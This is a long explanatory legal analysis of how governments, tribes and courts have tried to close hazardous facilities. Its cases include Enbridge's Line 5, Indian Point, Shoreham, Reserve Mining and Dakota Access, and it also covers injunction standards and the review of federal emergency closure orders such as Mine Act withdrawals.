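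Federal law forbids a new easement across tribal land unless the tribe consents, so the Band only had to refuse. Safety influenced its decision. Another Enbridge pipeline had spilled more than a million gallons of oil in Michigan in 2010, and the Band asked for detailed safety information before it turned the company down. A court might have struck down a state regulator's order for having that motive, but the Band's motive was irrelevant because a landowner does not have to justify keeping someone off its land.

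Enbridge argued that the Band had promised in 1992 to do whatever it reasonably could to help the company achieve its objectives, which included running the pipeline for 50 years. The Seventh Circuit refused to read such general language as giving up a tribe's control over its territory. Enbridge also relied on a provision of the Administrative Procedure Act that keeps a federal license in effect while an agency considers a proper renewal application. The company had applied in 2013, and the Interior Department had not issued a final decision. But the court held that the application was insufficient to keep the old easements in force because it lacked the Band's consent.

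The court held that the Pipeline Safety Act displaced the Band's nuisance claim, even though Enbridge did not contest on appeal that the eroding riverbank made the pipeline a nuisance. The Band had sued under federal common law, which judges develop where Congress has not acted. A federal statute displaces that law more easily than it preempts state law. The Act preserves "the tort liability of any person", but the court read this not to cover the Band's claim. It said that PHMSA, the federal pipeline regulator, had the power to deal with the riverbank. The ruling does not settle whether the Act would preempt a nuisance claim under state law.

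The Band may also get much more money. The district court had awarded it $5.15 million, most of it a share of Line 5's profits in proportion to the 2.33 miles of trespass. The other $740,699 was for what Enbridge gained by putting off the cost of a reroute. The Band's expert had valued that gain at about $296 million, but the district court multiplied it by 0.36 percent, the trespassing share of the pipeline's length, and then adjusted for the Band's share of ownership. Scudder found no logic in multiplying by 0.36 percent, since the whole gain came from delaying a bypass around the Band's land. Without that step, the calculation gives about $206 million. The appeals court also held that the Band probably could not collect both the share of profits and the gain from delay, and it left the choice to the district judge.

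The July 2026 ruling left the Band without a shutdown date. Judge Conley must now set new terms that give Enbridge time for the reroute but "no latitude beyond that parameter". The appeals judges suggested progress reports or financial penalties to keep the company working on the reroute. They also rejected Enbridge's claim that the pipeline treaty with Canada barred any injunction, because Canada accepted that an order allowing time for a reroute would respect the treaty.

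Construction has since run into problems. The August 2026 spill was the largest in Enbridge's history, according to *Wisconsin DNR tells Enbridge to stop work on pipeline* (Redman, 2026). Wisconsin's natural resources department said it had told Enbridge three times that the company needed approval to build a bypass around the damage. Enbridge (2026) maintains that the work complied with its existing permits or with its application to amend one, though a pending application is not a permit. In October the department alleged that work on the reroute itself had violated water quality, wetland and air pollution laws, according to *Wisconsin DNR notifies Enbridge of alleged violations on Line 5 reroute* (Kaeding, 2026). If the state halts that work, Enbridge will have a reason to ask Conley for more time.

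### Indian Point and the permits New York controlled

New York never ordered the Indian Point nuclear plant to close. Governor Andrew Cuomo had wanted it shut for years because a serious accident could threaten New York City, about 25 miles to the south. Federal law would have preempted an order that gave that reason, as it did Vermont's statutes. But the plant's federal licenses were due to expire in 2013 and 2015, and its owner, Entergy, needed two state approvals to renew them.

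The Clean Water Act gives states one indirect route to closure. Before a company can get a federal license for an activity that discharges into a river, the state must certify that the discharge will meet water quality standards. If the state refuses, the federal agency cannot issue the license. Indian Point took in as much as 2.5 billion gallons of Hudson River water a day for cooling and returned it warmer. In April 2010 New York refused the certificate, mainly because the cooling system killed close to a billion fish, eggs and larvae a year. The state wanted cooling towers, which Entergy considered far too expensive.

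The Coastal Zone Management Act required the other approval. It lets a state object to a federal license that conflicts with the state's federally approved coastal program, though the US secretary of commerce can override the objection. Entergy claimed that Indian Point was exempt from New York's program because of its age, but the state's highest court rejected the claim in November 2016. By then New York had objected to the renewal, and Entergy had sued in federal court, arguing that the objection was based on fear of radiation.

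Preemption was a weaker defense in New York than in Vermont because New York was using vetoes that Congress had given it. The purpose test still posed some risk to the state because its governor had been open about his fears, but no court reached that question. In January 2017 Entergy agreed to shut one reactor by April 2020 and the other by April 2021. In return, New York dropped its opposition and issued the permits. Entergy said low electricity prices were a major reason, much as it had at Vermont Yankee, so the permit dispute probably would not have been enough on its own to close the plant.

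The Indian Point plant ran throughout the dispute, even after its licenses reached their expiry dates. Entergy had applied for renewal in 2007, and a federal provision kept the licenses in force while the Nuclear Regulatory Commission considered the application. Enbridge later invoked the same provision without success. The last reactor shut down eleven years after New York refused the water certificate.

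### Shoreham and the refusal to plan for an evacuation

Local officials blocked the new Shoreham reactor on Long Island by declining to help with emergency planning. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission would not license a reactor for full power without an emergency plan for the area within about ten miles. Such plans usually depend on local police, roads and shelters. In February 1983, as the Long Island Lighting Company was finishing Shoreham, the Suffolk County legislature decided that no plan could protect residents in a serious accident and that the county would not take part in emergency planning. Governor Mario Cuomo supported the county.

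Supporters of the plant argued in federal court that federal law preempted this refusal. They lost in 1985 and again on appeal in 1987, because federal law did not require a county to take part in emergency planning. In 1986 the county also made it a crime to simulate its role in an emergency drill without its approval. A federal judge blocked that law as preempted, so the county could not stop the company and federal officials from testing a plan without it.

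Vermont had also hoped to close a reactor by doing nothing, but it first had to pass a statute requiring its legislature's consent, and courts could strike down that statute. At Shoreham, a federal rule made the county's cooperation necessary, and Congress could not easily have forced it to cooperate. In 1992 the Supreme Court held, in a case about radioactive waste, that Congress cannot order states to run a federal regulatory program.

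Shoreham's owner had written an emergency plan that relied on its own employees, but a state court ruled in 1985 that they had no authority to do police work such as directing traffic. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission changed its rule so that it could license a plant without local cooperation, on the assumption that officials would do their best in a real emergency. It granted Shoreham a full-power license in April 1989.

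By then the company had given up on the plant, agreeing in February 1989 to sell it to the state for one dollar in return for a series of rate increases. Shoreham had cost about $5.5 billion and never went into commercial operation, and the company's customers paid for much of it. The refusal had helped delay the plant's opening for years, while interest on the construction debt kept growing, but it had not legally prevented the plant from opening.

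### What the successful cases had in common

In each case federal law either gave the state or tribe its power or left it free to refuse. Illinois could set stricter air standards than the federal government, Hawaii could regulate the Navy's tanks, New York could withhold its water certificate, and the Band could withhold its consent. Michigan had no comparable grant of power in the Pipeline Safety Act, so its lawyers have worked hard to show that the state acted as a landowner. A state considering a closure order would do better to start from the permits, property and enforcement powers it already has than from the danger it wants to prevent.

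None of these closures rests on a final judgment that a state may shut a working facility because it is dangerous. Sterigenics, the Pentagon, Entergy and the Long Island Lighting Company all gave up before a court had to decide that, and the Band won on its property rights. The outcomes therefore depended largely on how long each owner could afford to fight. Sterigenics and the Long Island Lighting Company were paying for plants that earned little or nothing. Entergy was still selling power from Indian Point, and its settlement let it continue for three to four more years.

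## Injunctions and stays: who decides whether the facility runs during the case

The decision on whether a plant can run during a lawsuit can matter more than the final ruling. An owner who has to close the plant may give up before any court rules on the closure, as Sterigenics did in Illinois, while an owner who keeps it running can use the revenue to pay for the case. A judge often has to make this interim decision within days, before anyone has tested the evidence at a trial.

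Courts can suspend orders during an appeal because appeals are slow. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Nken v. Holder* (2009) that a decision "may in some cases come too late for the party seeking review".

### What the applicant has to show

The current test for a preliminary injunction comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc.* (2008), in which environmental groups had won limits on the Navy's use of sonar in training because of the danger to whales. The lower courts had required only a "possibility" of irreparable harm if the groups had a strong legal case. The Supreme Court called that standard too lenient, held that the harm must be likely, and lifted the limits that the Navy had challenged.

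*Nken*, a deportation case, sets out the test for a party that has already lost and wants a stay pending appeal. The two tests cover similar ground:

| | Preliminary injunction (*Winter*) | Stay pending appeal (*Nken*) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal case | The applicant will probably win | The applicant makes a strong showing that it will probably win |
| Harm to the applicant | Irreparable harm is likely without the injunction | The applicant will suffer irreparable harm without the stay |
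| Harm to others | The balance of hardships favors the applicant | Whether the stay will substantially injure the other parties |
| The public | The injunction is in the public interest | Where the public interest lies |

Roberts wrote in *Nken* that the strength of the applicant's legal case and the harm the applicant faces matter most. When the government opposes the applicant, judges treat the government's interests and the public's as the same.

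Harm is irreparable if a later award of money cannot make up for it. Lost revenue is usually not irreparable, but an owner generally cannot sue a state for revenue lost under an unlawful closure order, so many courts treat that loss as irreparable.

The party asking the court to act has to meet the test. An owner has to justify suspending a governor's order that is already in force, while a tribe that needs a judge to close a pipeline has to justify closing it. Two judges could therefore reach opposite results on the same evidence about identical pipes.

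### Orders for the first few days

The parties may need weeks to argue over a preliminary injunction. In the meantime, a judge can issue a temporary restraining order, even without hearing from the other side, if the applicant swears to facts showing that it would suffer immediate and irreparable harm before a hearing. The order lasts up to 14 days unless the judge extends it, according to Florida Justice's *Fed. R. Civ. P. 65*. The other side can ask the judge to dissolve it on two days' notice, as Counsel Stack's *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure* sets out.

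An appeals court can temporarily suspend a lower court's order with an administrative stay while the judges consider whether to grant a stay pending appeal. They do not have to apply the *Nken* factors first, and no rule limits how long the administrative stay can last. In a 2024 immigration case, Justice Amy Coney Barrett warned that appeals courts could use administrative stays to put off the harder decision about a stay pending appeal, and wrote that an administrative stay should last only as long as the judges need to make that decision.

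A party that obtains a restraining order or preliminary injunction normally has to post a bond to compensate the other side if the order turns out to have been wrong. The federal government is exempt, but states, tribes and environmental groups are not. Judges choose the amount, and in environmental cases they have often set it very low because few plaintiffs could afford a bond covering a large plant's full losses.

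### Reserve Mining

Reserve Mining Company, owned by two steel companies, processed iron ore at Silver Bay, Minnesota, on Lake Superior. It began operating in 1955 and soon began washing its waste rock, called tailings, into the lake. By the 1970s it was discharging about 67,000 tons a day. Minnesota had permitted the discharge on the theory that the tailings would sink into a trough some 900 feet deep. The federal government sued in February 1972, and three states and several environmental groups later joined the suit.

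The dispute was mainly about water pollution until June 1973, when the plaintiffs began to argue that the tailings contained fibers like those of asbestos, which causes cancer in workers who inhale it. Duluth and other towns drew their drinking water from the lake. Judge Miles Lord heard more than 100 witnesses over 139 days of trial. On April 20, 1974, he ordered Reserve to stop its discharges immediately, which meant closing the plant. He found that the discharges endangered the health of thousands of people and that Reserve had no plan to change its methods. Reserve had said closing would put its employees out of work. Lord replied that they could help build what the plant needed to stop the pollution, according to the Environmental Law Reporter (1974).

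The closure put 3,000 jobs and 12 percent of the country's iron ore output at risk, and it lasted less than three days, according to Resources' *Toxic Waters*. Lord refused to stay his order, so Reserve went to the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Minnesota. Three of its judges, who were at a conference in Springfield, Missouri, heard the lawyers there on the evening of April 22 and suspended the order.

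The same three judges explained their decision on June 4 in the Eighth Circuit's *Reserve Mining Company v. United States* (1974). Everyone agreed that an immediate closure would do enormous economic damage, so the judges thought the stay should depend on whether the plaintiffs had shown a danger to health. But nobody knew how many fibers people were taking in, because the counts could be nine times too high or nine times too low. Nobody knew what level was safe, either. Arnold Brown, a pathologist whom Lord had appointed to advise him, testified that he hadn't "the foggiest idea".

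The judges gave great weight to a study that found almost none of the fibers in tissue from people who had recently died in Duluth after drinking its water for at least 15 years. Brown said this showed that there was no emergency, though it did not clear the company. The judges concluded that "a bare risk of the unknown" was not proof, and that legislators should decide whether to resolve every doubt in favor of health.

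The judges were right that the evidence did not show a danger, but it could not have shown that the plant was safe either. They noted in a footnote that asbestos cancers appear 20 or more years after exposure begins. The plant had been running for 19 years. The judges also accepted that the plaintiffs could not have produced better evidence, because the science did not exist. On this reasoning, the less scientists understand a new kind of hazard, the better protected a plant's owner is from immediate closure.

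The judges expected Reserve to lose on ordinary pollution, so they suspended Lord's order for only 70 days and required the company to submit a plan within 25 days for cutting its discharges. The suspension outlasted the 70 days. The U.S. Supreme Court refused to lift it on July 9 and again on October 11, in *Minnesota v. Reserve Min. Co* (1974). Four justices added that the plaintiffs could ask again if the appeals court had not ruled by the end of January 1975. Justice William Douglas dissented and would have let the plant close.

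In March 1975 a larger panel of the appeals court took a more cautious view of the health evidence. The Eighth Circuit (1975) held that even a potential threat to health was serious enough for a court to act on. But it gave Reserve reasonable time to move its waste onto land rather than ordering the plant to close at once. In 1976 the court removed Lord from the case because it concluded that he had become an advocate against the company.

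Reserve began putting its waste in an inland pond in 1980, according to the Minnesota Historical Society's *United States of America v. Reserve Mining Company*. The plaintiffs had won on the main question, whether the dumping had to stop, but the company kept using the lake for about six years after Lord ordered it to stop at once. At the 1974 rate, each extra year would have added about 24 million tons of tailings.

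### Dakota Access

The Dakota Access pipeline carries crude oil nearly 1,200 miles from North Dakota to Illinois. It passes under Lake Oahe, a reservoir on the Missouri River, half a mile upstream of the Standing Rock Sioux Tribe's reservation. The tribe gets its drinking water from the lake. Because the federal government owns the land at the crossing, the pipeline needed an easement from the Army Corps of Engineers. The Corps granted one in February 2017 without preparing an environmental impact statement, the detailed study that federal law requires for projects with significant effects.

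In March 2020 Judge James Boasberg of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled that the Corps should have done the study, and he then had to decide what would happen while it did so. On July 6, in *Standing Rock Sioux Tribe v. U.S. Army Corps of Engineers* (2020), he canceled the easement and gave the company 30 days to empty the pipeline. The company said it could lose $643 million in the second half of 2020 and $1.4 billion in 2021. The tribes called such predictions "wildly exaggerated" because the pandemic had already cut demand for oil.

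Boasberg accepted that a shutdown would do some immediate economic harm. But courts in Washington normally cancel an unlawful federal approval, and the Corps and the company had to persuade him to make an exception. They failed, partly because the company had kept investing knowing that the tribes were challenging the project. He also worried that if the easement survived, the Corps and the company would have "little incentive" to finish the study on time.

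The appeals court dealt with the easement and the oil separately:

| Date | Decision | Easement | Oil |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 6, 2020 | Boasberg orders a shutdown | Canceled | Must stop by August 5 |
| July 14, 2020 | Appeals court grants an administrative stay | Canceled | Flowing |
| August 5, 2020 | Appeals court stays the shutdown | Canceled | Flowing |
| January 26, 2021 | Appeals court reverses the shutdown | Canceled | Flowing |
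| May 21, 2021 | Boasberg refuses an injunction | Canceled | Flowing |
| May 2026 | The Corps approves a new easement | Approved for 25 years | Flowing |

In *Standing Rock Sioux Tribe v. United States Army Corps of Engineers* (2020), the D.C. Circuit's administrative stay lasted 22 days, until the day the pipeline was supposed to be empty. That day the court stayed the shutdown because Judge Boasberg had not made the findings that an injunction requires. It refused to revive the easement because the Corps and the company had not shown that they would probably win that part of the appeal.

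In its full ruling the following January, the D.C. Circuit (2021) explained why a pipeline could lose its easement and keep running. If a court cancels a construction permit, construction has to stop. But an easement only lets a pipe occupy land, and a pipe without one is a trespass whether or not it contains oil. The Corps pointed out that operating an oil pipeline requires no federal permit. Before ordering the oil stopped, Boasberg would have to apply the test for a permanent injunction. That test resembles the *Winter* test, except that the plaintiff has already won the case and must also show that money would not be an adequate remedy.

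The judges called the case "quite unusual" and limited their ruling to its facts. A facility that needs a license to operate is more exposed to a shutdown than Dakota Access was, because a court that cancels the license also ends the owner's right to run the facility.

The tribes had already asked Boasberg for such an injunction while the appeal was pending. He refused it in May 2021 (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2021). He wrote that the tribes would suffer harm only if the pipe leaked under the lake, the leak was large, the oil rose through 92 feet of earth, and the company failed to contain it. They had not shown that any of these was likely. Federal records for 2010 to 2020 listed only one leak, of 1.7 barrels, from any crude oil pipeline installed with the same drilling method.

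The tribes argued that even a small chance of a catastrophe should be enough. Boasberg replied that his appeals court had made no exception for harms "of remote possibility but of great potential effect". He accepted that the severity of a harm could matter and that a plaintiff did not have to prove a probability above 50 percent, but he thought the tribes had shown only a minimal possibility of a catastrophe.

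Four months earlier, the appeals court had rejected a similar argument from the Corps and the company that the Corps could skip the environmental study because a spill was so unlikely. The judges answered that the government never knowingly approves pipelines or nuclear plants with a material prospect of catastrophic failure, so excusing agencies from the study when the probability is low would exempt many of the most dangerous projects. The easement was therefore unlawful even though the risk of a spill was small, but that risk did not justify stopping the oil.

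The Corps owned the land and could have ended the standoff by ordering the company off it, which required much less evidence than the tribes needed. It promised an initial decision by October 2020, then told Boasberg in April 2021 that it was still evaluating the situation and had no timetable. He wrote that the Corps had made a political choice by letting the oil flow, "the outcome it now owns".

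The Corps estimated in 2020 that the study would take about 13 months, but it did not approve a new easement until May 2026, so the pipeline ran for almost six years without one. The new easement lets the pipeline cross under the lake for another 25 years, and the latest federal approvals raise its capacity from 570,000 to 1.1 million barrels a day (Mindock, 2026, *A decade on, Standing Rock Sioux Tribe sues*). On October 9, 2026, the tribe sued again to overturn the easement decision and shut down the pipeline (Wild, 2026, *Standing Rock Sioux Tribe Files Lawsuit to Shut Down Dakota Access Pipeline*).

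### A worked example

Suppose a chemical plant stands next to a city. Closing it costs $2 million a day in lost profits and wages, and the case will take 500 days, so a closure costs $1 billion. If the plant runs, a serious accident during those 500 days would do $50 billion of damage. A judge who wanted to minimize the expected loss would multiply that damage by the chance of an accident and compare the result with $1 billion. The answer also depends on how much of the damage the owner could later repair or pay for:

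| Chance of an accident during the case | Expected damage if none is repairable | Expected damage if 90% is repairable |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $50 million | $5 million |
| 1% | $500 million | $50 million |
| 4% | $2 billion | $200 million |
| 25% | $12.5 billion | $1.25 billion |

If none of the damage is repairable, as with deaths, the judge should close the plant once the chance of an accident exceeds 2 percent, because 2 percent of $50 billion is $1 billion. If the owner could repair or pay for 90 percent of the damage, as with a leak it can clean up, only $5 billion counts as irreparable, and the threshold rises to 20 percent.

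Experts can easily disagree enough to change the result. The company's engineers might put the chance at 0.1 percent and the state's at 4 percent. In *Reserve Mining*, the highest plausible fiber count was 81 times the lowest. A judge who had to choose a probability from evidence like that could justify almost any row of the table.

The owner's losses may be repairable too. If the plaintiffs post a bond that would repay the owner $900 million of the $1 billion loss if the closure proves wrongful, only $100 million is irreparable, and the threshold falls to 0.2 percent. A large bond makes an early closure easier to justify, but few plaintiffs could afford one.

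Judges also have to consider who will probably win. In 1986 Judge Richard Posner of the Seventh Circuit proposed a formula for preliminary injunctions that multiplies each side's harm by the chance that that side is legally in the right. Suppose the state has ordered the plant to close, neither side's harm can be repaired, and the owner has an 80 percent chance of overturning the order. The expected cost of a mistaken closure is then 80 percent of $1 billion, or $800 million. The damage from letting the plant run counts for only 20 percent of its value, so the threshold rises from 2 to 8 percent. If the owner has only a 20 percent chance of winning, the threshold falls to 0.5 percent.

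This works well when the legal question is whether the plant is dangerous, but badly in a preemption case, where the question is whether the state had the authority to close it. Michigan may have had no power to close Line 5, but that does not reduce the danger to people who live near the pipeline.

The *Winter* test differs from this arithmetic because it requires irreparable harm to be likely before a judge weighs anything else. Suppose the state has issued no order, and neighbors ask a judge to close the plant on good evidence of a 4 percent chance of an accident. The expected damage is $2 billion, twice the cost of closing, but a judge who followed Boasberg would probably refuse because 4 percent is not "likely". If the state had already issued a valid order to close the plant, the owner would have to ask the judge to block it. The owner's losses would be certain, but it would also have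 to show a strong legal case, and the judge could weigh the $2 billion in expected damage against the owner.

### Whether the tests favor continued operation

Critics of these tests can point out that an owner can prove its losses from payrolls and sales contracts, while its opponents have to predict an accident that may never happen or an illness that may take decades to appear. If nobody has studied the danger, that counts against closure, even when the missing study is the government's fault. The tribes said the Corps' incomplete review had deprived them of information about the risk of a spill, and Boasberg answered that this kind of uncertainty "falls short" of the threat they had to show.

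The owner's case may also grow stronger as more workers and customers come to rely on the facility. Boasberg warned about this in 2020, saying that companies might build early and then cite the size of their investment as a reason not to stop.

The main reply is that judges also have to consider harm to the public. In *Reserve Mining* the appeals court said that any "demonstrable danger to the public health" had to come first. The Navy's argument in *Winter* also rested on a prediction that poorly trained crews might fail to detect enemy submarines. The Supreme Court did not require the Navy to prove this was likely, and held that the need for realistic training plainly outweighed the environmental groups' interests. Chief Justice Roberts wrote in 2012 that a state suffers irreparable injury whenever a court stops it from enforcing its own statutes. A state defending a closure statute could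 rely on that statement, but it would not help if federal law preempted the statute.

Courts also have a good reason to require that harm be likely, since almost any large industrial facility could cause a disaster. If a frightening possibility were enough, opponents could close most of them with an expert's affidavit. Boasberg made a similar point about the tribes' fear of a spill, writing that if fear alone counted as irreparable harm, the requirement "would not be much of a bar at all".

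This reply helps a government that can close a facility on its own authority, because the owner then has to ask for relief. It helps much less when the facility's opponents, including governments, need a judge to order the closure. In *Reserve Mining*, three states and the United States won a closure order but could not keep the plant closed for even three days.

The public interest can also favor the owner. Judge Conley kept Line 5 open across the Bad River reservation partly to protect energy consumers, and courts have also counted jobs in the owner's favor. But an owner that faces no imminent closure may get no interim relief, as happened to Entergy at Vermont Yankee in 2011.

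A judge can let a plant keep running under conditions. The conditions attached to the *Reserve Mining* stay made the company produce a plan that it had resisted providing during the trial. A judge could also require inspections, lower output or a fund for possible victims. These conditions reduce the expected damage while preserving most of the owner's revenue, which may be the best available result when nobody knows how large the risk is.

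### What *Trump v. CASA* changed

In June 2025 the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. CASA*, by six votes to three, that federal judges probably have no power to issue universal injunctions, which protect everyone a policy affects, including people who never sued. The case concerned President Trump's order restricting birthright citizenship, which several judges had blocked nationwide. Justice Barrett wrote that an injunction may be no broader than necessary to give the plaintiffs complete relief.

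The decision makes little difference to an owner fighting an order against its own plant, since it needs protection only for itself. It matters more when one order covers many facilities. If a state closed every plant that used a certain chemical and one company sued, a federal judge could normally protect only that company. The others would have to sue too or join a class action, which the Court still allows. Small owners might close because they could not afford a lawsuit.

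Opponents of a facility may lose less, because an injunction that shuts it down can still protect people who never went to court. Barrett gave the example of someone suing a neighbor for playing loud music at night. The only useful order is to turn the music down, which also benefits the other neighbors. Similarly, a court cannot close a pipeline for one tribe and leave it open for another.

The Court also left open in *CASA* whether judges can cancel a federal agency's action for everyone under the Administrative Procedure Act. Boasberg had used that remedy, called vacatur, to cancel the Dakota Access easement. If vacatur remains available, a company could ask a court to cancel a federal order covering a whole industry instead of seeking an injunction that protects only itself. *CASA* doesn't affect state judges, because it rests on the 1789 statute that gave federal courts their power to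 issue injunctions.

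## How courts review a federal agency's emergency closure order

An operator cannot use preemption against a federal closure order, but it can argue that no statute gave the agency the power to issue the order, that the agency should have heard from the operator first, or that the evidence did not support the order. It can also seek compensation, but not permission to reopen, by arguing that the closure is a taking, meaning a seizure or destruction of private property for which the Constitution requires the government to pay.

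### Whether Congress gave the agency the power

A federal agency has only the powers Congress gives it, even in an emergency. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman had his commerce secretary seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled six to three that he had no authority to do so, and the companies got their mills back. In August 2021 the Court ended a federal ban on evicting tenants during the COVID-19 pandemic. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had relied on a 1944 law that mentions fumigation and pest extermination, and six justices thought it could not support a ban covering most of the country. They expected Congress to "speak clearly" before an agency used a power of such economic importance. An order closing a whole industry is more vulnerable to this objection than one closing a single plant.

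For 40 years agencies had an advantage in disputes over what a statute means, because *Chevron*, a 1984 decision, required judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* in June 2024. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means, though they may still learn from an agency's experience. If a statute leaves a choice to the agency, for instance by telling it to do what is "appropriate", judges must respect that.

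An agency's order to close a plant under a vague emergency power is therefore more vulnerable to a court challenge than it was before 2024. Congress can protect closure orders by specifying when an agency may issue them.

### Closing first and holding the hearing later

The Constitution forbids the government from depriving anyone of property without due process of law, which ordinarily means some kind of hearing beforehand. Courts have long made an exception for emergencies.

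In October 1906, Chicago health inspectors demanded 47 barrels of poultry from a cold storage company to destroy them, saying the meat had gone bad. The company refused. It argued that there was no emergency, because the poultry would keep for three months in storage and the city could hold a hearing in that time. In *North American Cold Storage Co. v. City of Chicago* (1908), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the city could destroy the food before holding a hearing. The owner could sue afterward, and the officials would then have to convince a jury that the food had been unfit to eat. The company objected that the evidence would be gone by then, which is less of a concern with a closure order because the plant remains available for inspection.

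The inspectors had also stopped the company's entire business until it handed over the poultry, although the company typically held about $2 million of other goods. Peckham wrote that this seemed "arbitrary and wholly indefensible". The company's lawyers had chosen not to argue the point, so his remark was not a ruling, but an operator could quote it against an agency that shut a whole refinery because of one faulty unit.

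The U.S. Supreme Court later applied the same rule to a product that nobody thought was dangerous, in *Ewing v. Mytinger & Casselberry* (1950). Nutrilite was a food supplement made of alfalfa, watercress, parsley, minerals and synthetic vitamins. Salesmen used a booklet that at one time claimed it cured or greatly helped ailments from ulcers to deafness. The federal government seized shipments eleven times between September and December 1948 because officials considered successive versions of the booklet misleading. The Court allowed the seizures. Justice Douglas wrote that when only property is at stake, the owner need only get a hearing "at some stage".

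Justice Robert Jackson dissented. After a long trial, the lower court had found that the government brought so many cases to harass the company and damage its business before any judge could hear its defense. Jackson complained that the majority had not mentioned this finding. Justice Felix Frankfurter agreed with the majority about the Constitution and the statute, but he said he could not answer Jackson's objection and voted with him.

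*Ewing* is weaker support for closure orders than its language suggests, because the agency's finding in that case had no effect by itself. The attorney general had to decide whether to act on it, and each seizure began a lawsuit in which the company could defend itself. Neither check applies when an agency closes a plant on its own authority.

The U.S. Supreme Court considered emergency closure power in *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining and Reclamation Assn., Inc.* (1981). A 1977 law on surface coal mining requires the interior secretary to stop an operation immediately if an inspection finds a violation that puts the public in immediate danger or threatens serious, imminent environmental harm. A federal judge in Virginia had blocked these orders. He thought the criteria were too subjective, and pointed out that inspectors had issued three orders against one company that were overturned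 on appeal, after the company had lost significant money. He also thought the secretary should have to answer a request for temporary relief within 24 hours instead of the five days the law allowed.

The justices reversed him on both points. They held that the government may act before a hearing when it must act quickly to protect public health and safety. They considered the criteria specific enough because the test is whether a rational person "would not expose himself or herself to the danger" during the time needed to fix it. They also treated the three overturned orders as evidence that the appeals process worked.

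It worked slowly enough to cost the company money, and an owner in that position may never get the money back. Peckham had assumed that the victim of a mistake could sue for damages, but the 1946 statute that allows many injury claims against the federal government excludes those based on officials' discretionary decisions.

*Hodel* does not protect every emergency order. The coal companies had challenged the law in general, so the Court decided only whether its procedure could be fair, not whether inspectors had been right to close a particular mine. The Court also relied on the speed of the remedies, which began with the five-day answer and ended in court. An agency would have a much weaker defense if it closed a plant and offered a hearing a year later, or if it had known about the danger for months and so could have held the hearing first.

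### Mine inspectors and factory inspectors

Congress has given federal inspectors far more power over mines than over other workplaces. Under the Mine Act, an inspector who finds an imminent danger must determine how much of the mine it affects and order the operator to remove everyone from that area except people with specified jobs, such as fixing the problem. The order must describe the danger in detail. It takes effect at once and lasts until an inspector finds that the danger has passed or a reviewing body cancels it. The U.S. Code's *Title 30—Mineral Lands and Mining* gives the operator 30 days to challenge the order before an independent commission, which must offer a hearing "forthwith". In the meantime, neither the commission nor a court may grant a stay, which challengers of closure orders usually seek.

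Under the Act, if an inspector finds conditions that are not yet an imminent danger but may become one, and existing technology cannot correct them, the inspector can only issue a notice. The labor secretary must then investigate further and offer a public hearing before ordering anyone out.

*Hodel* does not settle whether Congress may bar temporary relief entirely, because the surface mining law allowed operators to request it. Defenders of the Mine Act can argue that its closure orders usually cover only the dangerous part of a mine, and that miners could die if a judge suspended an order by mistake.

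An inspector who finds the same kind of danger in a factory cannot order a closure. Under the workplace safety law passed in 1970, the inspector warns the workers and the employer and recommends that the labor secretary ask a federal judge for an order. According to OSHA's *Procedures to Counteract Imminent Dangers*, the judge can order the employer to remove the danger and keep people away from it. If the secretary arbitrarily refuses to seek an order, workers at risk can sue to make the secretary do so.

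| | Mine Act | Surface mining law | Workplace safety law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who stops the work | An inspector | The interior secretary, acting through inspectors | A federal judge, at the labor secretary's request |
| When the operator gets a hearing | Afterward | Afterward | Usually before; an order without notice lasts at most five days |
| Temporary relief | None | The secretary must answer a request within five days | The ordinary rules for injunctions apply |

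Congress debated at length before requiring the Labor Department to get a court order to shut a plant, as the U.S. Supreme Court recounted in *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980). One House bill would have let the department shut a plant on its own for up to five days. A Senate version allowed 72 hours and required a regional director to agree. Opponents did not want officials to cripple a business without a judge's approval, and they worried that the department would be drawn into labor disputes. Representative Dominick Daniels, who sponsored the House bill, said there was "no documentation" for business groups' fear of abuse, but he dropped the provision anyway. He predicted that the department could get a court order "within a matter of minutes rather than hours".

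Factory workers have one way to protect themselves without waiting for a judge. In *Whirlpool*, the Court upheld a regulation that lets employees refuse a task if they reasonably believe it could kill or seriously injure them and they have no reasonable alternative. But they cannot make the employer fix the problem or evacuate other people, and they risk being fired if a court later decides they acted unreasonably.

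The two designs put the risk on different people. Under the Mine Act, an operator loses production that it may never recover if an inspector wrongly empties a mine. If the Labor Department must go to court first and needs a day to find a judge and prepare its papers, the workers spend that day next to the hazard. The Mine Act's approach makes most sense where an accident, such as a methane explosion, could kill many people before anyone could get to court.

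### The government's first attempt to close a whole mine

Withdrawal orders work badly against an operator that corrects each hazard and then lets another develop. The Mine Act therefore also lets the labor secretary ask a federal judge for an injunction against an operator whose pattern of violations is a continuing hazard to miners. The government did not use this power for 33 years.

The U.S. Department of Labor first used its power to seek an injunction over a mine's pattern of violations on November 3, 2010, against Massey Energy's Freedom mine in Pike County, Kentucky. Seven months earlier, an explosion at Massey's Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia had killed 29 miners. Freedom employed about 130 miners, according to LAist's *Labor Dept. Asks Court To Close Massey Mine In Ky*. The mine released about 1.8 million cubic feet of methane a day and had suffered six major roof falls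 since August. In eight regular inspections between July 2008 and June 2010, inspectors had issued 1,952 citations and 81 orders there, according to the Department of Labor's *MSHA asks for preliminary injunction against Freedom Energy Mining Co*. The government asked the judge to close the mine until Massey had corrected every hazard and set up a safety program that regulators approved.

Massey soon announced that it would shut the mine for good. Judge Amul Thapar refused to dismiss the case because about 60 miners would still be working underground for months to remove equipment. On January 5, 2011, the day a three-day hearing was due to begin, the two sides settled. According to Michigan Public's *Landmark Coal Mine Safety Enforcement Case Settled* (2011), Massey denied any pattern of violations but agreed that the court could punish it for contempt if it broke the safety plan.

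The settlement gave inspectors power to remove miners immediately over a wide range of hazards. Massey had to pay those miners for up to a week while they were idled and then offer them equivalent work within 60 miles, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *US Labor Department, Massey Energy reach settlement agreement* (2011). These terms went well beyond what the law normally required. But the government never got a ruling on how bad a pattern of violations has to be before a judge should close an entire mine. At the time of the settlement, it had not filed a second case.

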